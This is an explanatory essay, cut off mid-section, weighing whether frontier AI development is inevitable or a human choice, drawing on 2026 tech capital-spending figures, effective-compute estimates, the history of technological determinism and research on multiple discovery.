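# Is AI development inevitable, or a human choice? Corporate investment, regulation and the expected payoff of intervention

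## What does it mean to call AI development inevitable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming or planning. For decades it was mainly an academic field. It is now the core business of several of the world's largest companies, and the industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year making it more capable. Some people think this will continue whatever anyone decides, while others think it continues because a few firms choose to pay for it, and that law could make them stop or change course.

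A reader of the American news site Talking Points Memo argued in an email, which the site summarized, that private investment is driving a transformative technology and that the change is coming "regardless of what anyone thinks". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also writes that emerging technology follows money, but he adds that regulation rewards some uses and punishes others. He concludes, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." The two disagree about whether anyone outside the companies can control AI.

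Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train models at or near the highest level of capability. A model is the trained program that performs an AI system's tasks. These companies all depend on compute, the processing power for training and running models, which comes mainly from specialized chips in large data centers. Pacing, a newer term, means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni credit Wang with coining the term. It spread through *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies. A pause goes further by temporarily stopping a defined activity, such as training more capable models.

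### Four claims in one word

People who call AI inevitable may mean any of these:

1. People will develop some AI.
2. People will develop AI that matches or exceeds them at nearly all work.
3. They will do so at the present pace.
4. The AI they build will take its present form.

Hardly anyone now disputes that people will develop some AI. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, calls its wide use "already a fact". The dispute is about AI that can do nearly all human work, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI far beyond the human level is called superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defines in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, with every interface that a person working remotely would have. The essay *Keep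 the Future Human* accepts AI but denies that AGI must follow, and describes its inevitability as "a choice masquerading as fate". It favors "amazing AI tools" for medicine, research and consumer products, under hard global limits that would hold general capability at about the human level.

Amodei accepts that powerful AI is coming but denies that its speed is fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but also says that developers must slow down enough to get through the coming period safely. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) suggested that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on safety research.

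AI's present form is the product of several decisions. *AI's biggest secret*, a 2025 essay in the British magazine Prospect, identifies four: whether to aim at AGI or at tools for people, whether to automate tasks or create new ones for workers, whether to build huge all-purpose models or specialized ones (such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins), and whether countries develop AI as rivals or partly together. People can try to change AI's form without trying to change the overall pace of its development. Supporters of "defensive accelerationism" take roughly this approach. They want to speed up technologies that make the world safer, so that these exist before the dangerous ones do. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave as his model case the seatbelt, which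 someone could have invented before the car. He thinks the idea is important but hard to carry out, because whoever tries it has to identify two workable technical paths, find one that others are not already pursuing, and foresee the consequences of each.

### Inevitable for whom, and by when

For policy purposes, an outcome is inevitable if it will happen under every policy that people could realistically adopt. Let F be the set of those policies, and let O be an outcome with a date attached, such as "AGI exists by 2035". O is inevitable if Pr(O | p), the probability of O given policy p, is close to 1 for every p in F. It is contingent if at least one policy in F would lower that probability appreciably.

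Being inevitable is a stronger condition than being likely. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a probability of 95 percent, mainly because she expects no government to interfere. If a treaty that governments could realistically sign would lower that probability to 40 percent, then AGI by 2035 is very likely but still depends on what governments choose.

Whether AI development is inevitable therefore depends largely on what belongs in F, which depends on who is choosing. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. One firm acting alone may be unable to change the outcome, but the employees who signed the paper do not conclude that nobody can. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing the whole frontier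 at once. They say the world now lacks these tools, so building them would in effect enlarge F.

Political will is the harder case. The founder of Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, argues in *AI is not inevitable* that the barriers to a halt are political, not technical. As a determinist could reply, a political barrier can sometimes block a policy as surely as a technical one. But present reluctance is not enough to rule out a policy. If it were, every choice people are now making would be inevitable merely because they are making it. A fairer test is whether those with the power to act have the means to carry out the policy and could come to want it in the time available.

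Neither determinism nor free will settles whether AI development is inevitable. If the laws of nature fix every event in advance, then the AI boom was inevitable, but so was every election result and every seatbelt law. "Inevitable" in that sense applies to everything, so a legislator learns nothing about AI in particular from it. One can still ask whether a different policy would have led to a different result, just as the temperature of a room depends on the thermostat's setting even though a thermostat is a deterministic device. And people with free will may still be unable to stop something that thousands of others can do without them.

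People may be able to delay a technology even if nobody can prevent it. The journalist Garrison Lovely makes this distinction in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). He grants that, over many millennia, there is no way to know that humans will never build AGI. But the industry, as he hears it, claims that AGI is imminent and resistance futile, and he replies that it matters a great deal whether AGI comes in five years, 20 or 100. As evidence that decisions affect the date, he cites GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The computing power to train it existed more than a decade before OpenAI did so, but people did not know whether it was worth doing.

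Dafoe reads the history of AI in almost the opposite way. He told 80,000 Hours that key insights about training neural networks came long before they had much effect, because compute still cost too much. Once it became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, and someone was likely to make the breakthrough soon. He sees "a seeming inevitability" in the time window. Both accounts can be right, because a computer large enough to train GPT-2 can exist years before computers are cheap enough for a student to test a hunch. In the years between, someone with money has to decide that the attempt is worthwhile, and that decision can change when the breakthrough happens.

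Whether anyone should resist AI is a separate question from whether resistance could work, and Amodei's phrase "infeasible and undesirable" answers both. Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and developers can make it safe. Only the first bears on whether a pause could work, since it assumes that some states would carry on. The other two are reasons for not wanting a pause. People can also expect defeat and resist anyway. The founder of Evitable writes in *AI is not inevitable*, "I don't care how bad the odds look."

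### Technological determinism and its critics

Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, treats the claim that AI is inevitable as the latest version of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society mostly adapts to it. People have said the same of the printing press and the automobile. Eisikovits, a philosopher at UMass Boston, finds the argument exaggerated and oversimplified where AI is concerned, and offers the smartphone as a warning. For about fifteen years, Americans treated phones and social media as a fact of life. Then evidence emerged of harm to teenagers' mental health, and school districts across the country started to ban phones. The example is good evidence that people can change how a technology is used in daily life, but weaker evidence that they can keep it from arriving at all, since nobody stopped making smartphones.

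Dafoe, who wrote his thesis on the subject, outlined its academic history for 80,000 Hours. From the 1960s to the 1980s, several scholars described technology as a nearly independent force. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", with people as its cogs. Jacques Ellul wrote of "la technique", the pull of whatever works best, under which people still choose, but under pressure. Langdon Winner, one of the most prominent of these scholars, wrote of technology as autonomous. A later generation, the social constructivists, replied that anyone who studies an invention closely finds people with interests and competing visions, and many dead ends, rather than a Machine. Nothing guaranteed that the bicycle would look the way it does. By the time Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell, "technological determinism" had become critics' label for a position that supposedly no serious person held.

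In 2015 Dafoe argued that both sides can be correct, each at its own scale. He observed that scholars who study single inventions tend to conclude that outcomes depend on individuals and ideas, while scholars who study centuries find trends that no individual seems able to change. He compared them to scientists studying water. Some show that wind makes ripples or that thrown stones make waves, and one reports that the water level follows the Moon. The others would be wrong to dismiss that report just because nobody can yet explain it. Determinism also lacked a mechanism, and Dafoe suggested military and economic competition.

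The mechanism works by selection. Any group is free to ignore a new technology, but if another group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the first must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to its rival. Wars can be rare, because people anticipate the threat and act before it arrives. Earlier critics of determinism said that technology only opens a door. Dafoe agrees, and adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

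Dafoe's main case is Japan. In his telling, the government under the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. Japan kept this policy for roughly two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. The case fits the theory well, but it also shows that the theory allows for long delays. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan from invasion, giving it time that a state on the Asian steppe would not have had. Dafoe says that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, though he thinks it still constrains what states do.

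Constructivists argue that calling AGI inevitable deprives citizens of the chance to imagine it differently. Dafoe replies that people who want to shape history need an accurate picture of where they can change its course, or they will spend their effort where competition will cancel it out.

### The main camps

Determinists argue that AGI would be so valuable that if one company or country declined to build it, another would. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible" (quoted by Lovely in The Guardian). Supporters of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement, go further and argue that AGI follows from the second law of thermodynamics. The startup Mechanize has published a longer argument based on physics and economics.

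Advocates of a halt want governments to prevent superintelligence altogether, because it could kill everyone. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes that case in the podcast *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) and calls on the United States, China and other countries to stop it together. Evitable's founder argues more from uncertainty, holding that a large risk of catastrophe is not worth taking while there is a tolerable way to avoid it. *AI is not inevitable* proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, under an agreement that governments would verify. The founder argues that this could work because building AI at this scale takes concentrated supply chains, unprecedented investment and government support.

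Advocates of pacing see the speed of AI development as the danger. AI models have begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and Amodei fears it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he thinks an extra year would be more useful now. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take adequate time to make each one safe, and let outside evaluators confirm that they had.

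Critics of corporate power ask who makes these decisions. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, argued in a Carnegie Council interview that technology reflects deliberate human decisions about what to build and who benefits. According to the Prospect essay, a small group of companies and executives now decides, and Silicon Valley knows how to make money from automation and advertising but not from tools that complement workers. Eisikovits adds that people who make a living from AI have an obvious interest in it seeming inevitable. Karpf extends this point to Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development. He believes Amodei is sincere but objects that every proposal benefits Anthropic. Amodei compares his outside evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them.

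## Who pays for AI development, and could the money stop?

The simplest argument that AI development is a choice starts from what it costs:

1. Building AI at the frontier takes enormous spending.
2. Only a few firms can supply it.
3. Their boards and investors decide each year whether to go on.
4. Frontier AI therefore depends on decisions that people could make differently.

The 2026 figures support the claims about cost and concentration. But companies have already committed much of the money for the next few years, and if one refused to pay, another might pay instead.

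### What the companies spend

The biggest spenders are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their capital spending, which covers data centers, servers and other long-lived equipment, at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. Their spending plans for the full year also grew between January and October. In the table below, Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), and the rest come from Fitzgerald.

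| Company | Spent in Q3 2026 | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140+ billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $640+ billion | $720–740 billion |

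Not all of this spending goes to AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for about $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending. Still, Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry seriously slows down.

Much of the money goes to chipmakers. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93 percent of it from data centers, as Xinhua (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold growth in 2023.

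Some of the best-known AI developers rent most of their computers. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and the facilities around it between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wrote in 2025 that Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap cloud computing, and that OpenAI in return committed to buy billions of dollars' worth and share its future revenue. Anthropic also made similar arrangements with Amazon and Google. Few universities or public bodies can pay on this scale. Industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, cited in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026).

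### Contracts and borrowed money

Boards revise their spending plans during the year. Meta raised the bottom of its spending range by $5 billion in October, and Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because suppliers were late. But contracts signed years ahead leave boards less freedom than the argument from investment implies. By the end of September, Alphabet had committed to buying $924.4 billion of chips, servers, electricity and other things, including video rights (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That is more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. Alphabet had also signed $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet begun, and guaranteed $98.5 billion for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Some of these commitments run past 2031.

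Construction adds to the delay, because a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Spending decisions in late 2026 therefore largely determine what opens in 2028. A company can still renegotiate a contract, pay to leave it, or abandon a half-finished building. But each commitment makes stopping more expensive and gives the company more reason to fight a law that would require it to stop.

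The companies are also becoming more dependent on outside money. In the third quarter, Alphabet's capital spending equaled 121 percent of the cash its business brought in (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, more than covering the $9.1 billion gap. Amazon had $14.8 billion of spare cash over one twelve-month period and a shortfall of $42.4 billion over the next.

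Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, says the same of the five biggest technology companies together. Fitzgerald's figures for the past twelve months are less dramatic. The four companies he examines still had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The drop matters because companies that pay for data centers out of profits can ignore skeptical lenders, but they lose that freedom if they have to sell bonds every quarter.

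### How much of the growth does money buy?

Suppose the companies stopped increasing their spending. AI would still improve, because chips get cheaper and researchers find better ways to use them. To estimate how much, researchers use "effective compute", which counts both the computing power that goes into training a model and how efficiently the software uses it:

effective compute = dollars × compute per dollar × software efficiency

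Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and that the cost of training has grown 3.5× a year. By these estimates, compute per dollar has grown about 1.43× a year (5 ÷ 3.5), close to Epoch's separate estimate of 1.49× for AI chips since 2023.

Software progress is much harder to measure. Researchers usually estimate how much less compute it takes to reach the same capability a year later. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates of about 3× or 4× a year, including one from Amodei. Another of these comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which estimated about 3× from the falling prices of running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the gain at 4× or 5×, depending on which models set the scale,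 with intervals reaching 10×.

Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and found estimates from about 1.1× to 300×. His best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is 10×, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. He adds that this guess might change from day to day.

The table below shows yearly growth in effective compute for several values in Ho's range. "Frozen" means companies spend as much on training next year as this year, so the dollar term stops growing.

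| Software gain per year | Growth at present | Growth if spending is frozen | Growth if spending is frozen and most software gains need more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 2.9× | 1.8× |
| 3× | 15× | 4.3× | 2.0× |
| 10× | 50× | 14× | 3.0× |
| 50× | 250× | 71× | 4.9× |

With a software gain of 3×, for example, present growth is 3.5 × 1.43 × 3, or about 15× a year. Without the 3.5× from rising budgets, it would be 4.3×. On a logarithmic scale, which allows multiplied factors to be compared as shares, rising budgets supply 46 percent of the growth, cheaper compute 13 percent, and better software 41 percent. With a software gain of 10×, the budget's share drops to 32 percent. A budget freeze would therefore slow AI development but fall far short of stopping it, since a year's worth of growth would take about 1.9 years with the 3× software gain, or 1.5 years with the 10× gain.

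That assumes software would keep improving at the same rate, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it reconstructs to two changes. Developers moved from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which today's language models use, and they found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more when a developer uses more compute. According to Ho's summary, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a training run of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations, but 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Growing budgets can therefore make software seem to improve quickly even when nobody has invented anything new.

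The right-hand column of the table assumes that 88 percent of future software gains work this way. Under a freeze, compute would grow 1.43× a year instead of 5×, which is 22 percent of its former rate on a logarithmic scale. Software would then keep the 12 percent of its progress that doesn't depend on compute growth and 22 percent of the remaining 88 percent, or just under a third in total. A software gain of 3× a year would shrink to 1.4×, and one of 10× to 2.1×. At these rates, a year's worth of present growth in compute and software combined would take nearly four years.

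This is an illustration, not a forecast. The 88 percent describes the past, and the experiments behind it used at most 10<sup>18</sup> operations, which the researchers extrapolated to 10<sup>23</sup>. Ho also noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks better data explains more easily. But he reports that Anthropic and OpenAI spend billions on data, so a freeze on all their spending would slow that kind of progress too. Testing a new algorithm also uses compute, because it requires training models with it.

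Other facts suggest that a freeze would have less effect. Part of the growth in training compute comes from longer runs, which Epoch AI estimates have lengthened by about 1.53× a year. A company with a fixed number of chips could lengthen its runs further, or move chips from serving customers to training. AI models might also take over the research. In economic models of this possibility, the outcome depends on how much software progress an increase in research effort brings. If the returns are above a certain threshold, each improvement speeds up the next, even with no new chips. Ho found published estimates both above and below that threshold.

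*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives more weight to money. It finds that compute at the frontier grew close to 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute would account for about four-fifths of the combined increase. But the paper also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so a company with poor methods could improve a great deal without a larger budget.

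By the same arithmetic, the claim that only a few firms can pay holds for the frontier, which keeps moving, but becomes less true each year for any fixed level of capability. If compute per dollar improves 1.43× a year and software 3×, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $13 million in three years. Some estimates imply a much faster fall. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates only how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability declines. But *Secret Sauce* finds that developers keep a meaningful part of their methods secret, so followers may take longer to catch up than such figures suggest.

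### Would someone else pay?

A determinist can accept all of this and still deny that anyone has a choice. On this view, investment follows expected returns. If AI looks profitable, a company that withdraws only makes room for another.

For a single company, this is probably right. When chips are scarce, any that Microsoft declines go to the next buyer. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum reports. Revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had grown 48 percent, and Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The AI Now Institute's 2025 description of AI as an unproven technology with little market demand no longer fits.

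If Microsoft halved its planned $170 billion and others replaced a share r of the missing money, total spending would fall by (1 − r) × $85 billion. This fall is the counterfactual effect of Microsoft's decision, meaning the difference between total spending with it and without it. If r were 0.9, the fall would be $8.5 billion, or about 1 percent of what the four companies plan to spend, although people inside Microsoft would see a cut of $85 billion.

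But r depends on how many companies withdraw. If all four halved their spending, others would have to provide about $365 billion a year to replace it, and it is hard to see who could, at least quickly. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. A large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of the biggest American one. The structural reply is therefore strong against a company that acts alone, but much weaker against a law that binds all of them. It is a separate question whether governments would pass such a law while competing with one another, and whether they could enforce it through the supply of chips.

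Expected returns also depend on people's judgment. Meta told investors that its Muse models take a great deal of compute to run, but that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and profitable once their revenue has grown. That may well happen, but Meta is spending on the basis of a forecast. The AI Now Institute thinks fear of missing out has driven much of the boom. Prospect's *An AI-enabled world isn't inevitable* (2025) criticizes investors for treating a possible future full of AI as certain and never asking whether it is desirable.

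Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has given investors an answer close to the determinist's. Fitzgerald quotes him as saying it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". Jassy was describing a $220 billion spending plan that he helps to set. Yet he has a point, because if Amazon took 25 years, its customers would go elsewhere.

Fitzgerald also counted how often executives mentioned superintelligence when they presented their results, and found no mentions at Amazon or Alphabet. Executives at both companies justified the spending by citing demand for cloud services. So investors can pay for most of what superintelligence would require without wanting it, or even thinking about it. Persuading them that superintelligence is a bad idea therefore might not stop the money.

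### The sell-off of autumn 2026

In late October, investors began to balk. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent on October 29, the day after it reported its results. It was the worst trading day in the company's history and erased about $500 billion of market value, according to Chittum. Amazon's shares dropped about 7 percent that evening. Microsoft's had risen about 4 percent the day before, after stronger results, so investors were not yet rejecting heavy AI spending in general. Part of the worry about Alphabet was that AI might take business from Google Search, which helps pay for AI development. Search's growth had slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 12 percent in the third.

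The selling spread in November. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record (The Next Web, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

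These falls weaken the argument that capital is always replaceable. If one company cuts its investment, a rival can take its place, but when investors doubt the whole industry, its rivals face the same problem. A lower share price does not take away money that a company already has, but it makes new money more expensive to raise. After a fall of 13 percent, Alphabet would have to issue about 15 percent more shares to raise the same amount.

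The selling had not visibly reduced any company's spending plans by the end of October either. Alphabet kept its plan for 2026 and said it would spend significantly more in 2027, and Amazon also expected to spend more. But the companies announced those plans before the falls of November, so they are poor evidence of what boards will do if investors stay nervous.

If the money stopped, it would be odd to call that a human choice in the sense that the argument from investment needs. On November 5, thousands of people sold shares to avoid losing money, many because they expected others to sell, and nobody decided that AI should slow down. A crash that halted frontier AI would prove that its development is not inevitable, but not that anyone controls it. It would also be a crude way to slow down, since companies short of cash might cut safety research along with everything else, and the race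 could resume as soon as prices recovered.

Investors who sold because of the midterms evidently believed that politicians could change what AI companies earn. A legislature that makes developers pay for the harm they cause, or that refuses permits for data centers, lowers the expected return on every affected project. Investors then respond out of self-interest, as they do to bad earnings. Market pressure can therefore be impersonal and still depend on rules that people write. Legislators can also raise returns with subsidies or tax breaks.

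### What would remain if investment stopped

If new investment stopped, anyone with enough existing AI chips could still train models, though without the yearly increase in scale. In January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chips often used as a yardstick, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year.

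Financial failure would not necessarily take the chips out of use either. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, carried heavy debt in 2025, according to the AI Now Institute. If a company like that went bankrupt, its creditors would have a strong incentive to keep the machines running or sell them cheaply. A crash could even lower the price of compute for developers who cannot afford it now.

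Knowledge would last even longer. Anyone with a trained model's files can copy them and run the model on suitable hardware, and researchers could keep refining published methods. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on the tests that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that this price is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. If investment stopped, some of that decline would stop too, but today's capabilities would probably keep spreading.

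The chips would eventually wear out or become obsolete. Alphabet assumes a useful life of six years for its servers, though that is an accounting estimate and many could run longer. So a halt lasting into the 2030s would gradually shrink the supply of computing power, while a halt of a year or two would leave nearly all of it in place.

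## Do physics and economics fix which technologies appear?

If today's companies stopped investing, their chips and knowledge would remain, and determinists expect that someone else would use them. The fullest recent case for this view is *The future of AI is already written* (2025), by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize. Their San Francisco startup trains AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to write software. Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that Google was negotiating a deal for the company, which had about 35 people, for more than $1.5 billion in August 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* that Google had hired the startup's talent by September.

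The founders argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the bottom of a valley even if people put barriers in its way.

### The argument in six steps

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, the invention soon follows, and often several people make it independently.
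3. Societies with no contact arrive at the same basic technologies, which suggests that a problem often has only one efficient solution.
4. Bans hold only where people have a substitute that works about as well and costs about as much.
5. AI that replaces workers has no such substitute, because a tool that helps workers still needs workers.
6. Governments can therefore delay this kind of AI but cannot prevent it.

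Hardly anyone disputes the first step, that some inventions require others, as telescopes required lenses. But this doesn't fix the order of inventions that don't depend on each other. Ten such inventions could appear in more than 3.6 million different orders. Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI startup Workshop Labs, makes this point about weapons in *Technocalvinism*, a section-by-section reply to the Mechanize founders. People don't need bigger arrows before they can build bigger shields, so in principle they could develop defenses against cyberattacks before the attacks.

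### How replaceable is an inventor?

The founders' examples for the second step are striking cases of near-simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminum, by dissolving aluminum oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design. Bell's was the fifth filing that day and Gray's the thirty-ninth. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, a month before Frank Whittle ran his in Britain.

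The sociologist Robert K. Merton called such cases "multiples". He thought they were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him even proposing that all scientific discoveries are multiples in principle. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many discoveries unpublished when he died, and other scientists made them again.

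Famous coincidences are a poor guide to how often independent discovery happens, because people remember them. Merton collected 264 multiples, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand, but these lists don't measure what share of all discoveries are multiples. *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure that share, including one that tracked new technical terms in evolutionary biology from 2007 onward. Of 3,488 terms that other papers later used, 197 (5.6 percent) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those pairs probably came from a single author, so the review estimates 2 or 3 percent.

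A simple model shows what such a figure would mean for the theory. Suppose that people reach a certain discovery independently, at random, at an average rate of λ per year. A second person counts as an independent discoverer if he or she gets there within w years of the first, before the news spreads. Then:

share of discoveries that are multiples = 1 − e<sup>−λw</sup>

average extra wait if the first discoverer had never existed = 1/λ years

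If 2.5 percent of discoveries are multiples and news takes a year to spread, the average extra wait is about 40 years. If news takes three months, the wait is about 10 years. For the wait to be only two years, about 39 percent of discoveries would have to be multiples if news takes a year to spread, or 12 percent if it takes three months.

These waits are not estimates for important inventions. Most new technical terms in biology are minor, and few people would have been looking for the same thing. Many more people compete for prized discoveries, so λ should be much higher for them. But in the model, an invention that is certain to arrive eventually can still come decades later without a particular person.

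The largest recent test favors Merton. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for breakthroughs in a database of more than 40 million journal articles. They used the disruption index, which measures whether a paper replaces the work it builds on:

D = (N<sub>i</sub> − N<sub>j</sub>) / (N<sub>i</sub> + N<sub>j</sub> + N<sub>k</sub>)

Here N<sub>i</sub> is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, N<sub>j</sub> the number that cite both, and N<sub>k</sub> the number that cite only the references. A high score means that later researchers cite the new paper but not its predecessors. Li and colleagues took 12,564 highly cited papers with scores above 0.2, grouped those that had displaced the same earlier paper, and treated each group as a multiple discovery. They concluded that breakthroughs do come in multiples, with a few very large groups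 and many small ones. This uneven distribution contradicts the simplest model, in which every discovery has the same chance of being made twice, and means that an average rate like the one above describes few actual discoveries well.

This method may count some false multiples and miss some real ones, though. Two papers can displace the same paper without making the same discovery, or without making it independently. One of their examples pairs the 1953 paper on DNA by James Watson and Francis Crick with one by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray results before they finished their model. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that the index is too vague to support any conclusion about innovation. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) finds that the index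 can also miss multiples. If one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, researchers will later cite both, and the index will score the citing paper as a follow-up.

### One inventor and a whole society

Even if every discovery were made independently by more than one person, the theory would still have to account for the conditions those people shared. Aluminum did not depend on either Hall or Héroult alone, but both needed a cheap, strong electric current, which the new dynamos could supply. Bell and Gray both worked in a country where telegraph companies would pay for a way to send more messages down a wire. Without the dynamos, both Hall and Héroult might have failed, and so might Bell and Gray without the telegraph companies.

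Simultaneous discovery is evidence that an invention was likely even without any one of its inventors, given the conditions they shared, such as funding, demand and law. The claim that society has no choice also requires that the invention was likely without those conditions. Simultaneous discoveries can't show that, because the conditions were present every time.

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Social needs or developments within the science can direct that attention. The Mechanize founders quote Merton on how common multiple discoveries are but leave out the condition about attention, the one governments and investors can influence. Li and colleagues likewise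 call breakthroughs inevitable "under the right intellectual conditions", and add that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when they happen. Simonton gives conditions less weight and treats chance as the primary cause of scientific creativity, with logic, genius and the spirit of the age helping or hindering it.

Any single AI company looks replaceable. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that no company's lead has lasted. Google was far ahead in 2017 and OpenAI a few years later, and since then the top three have kept changing places. Patel suspects that poached employees, rumors or reverse engineering have erased each lead. If so, followers catch up quickly partly because they learn from the leader, unlike Hall and Héroult, who worked independently. A law that slowed the leader could then slow the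 followers too.

### The two years before GPT-4

The founders give one example from AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022, only about two years later.

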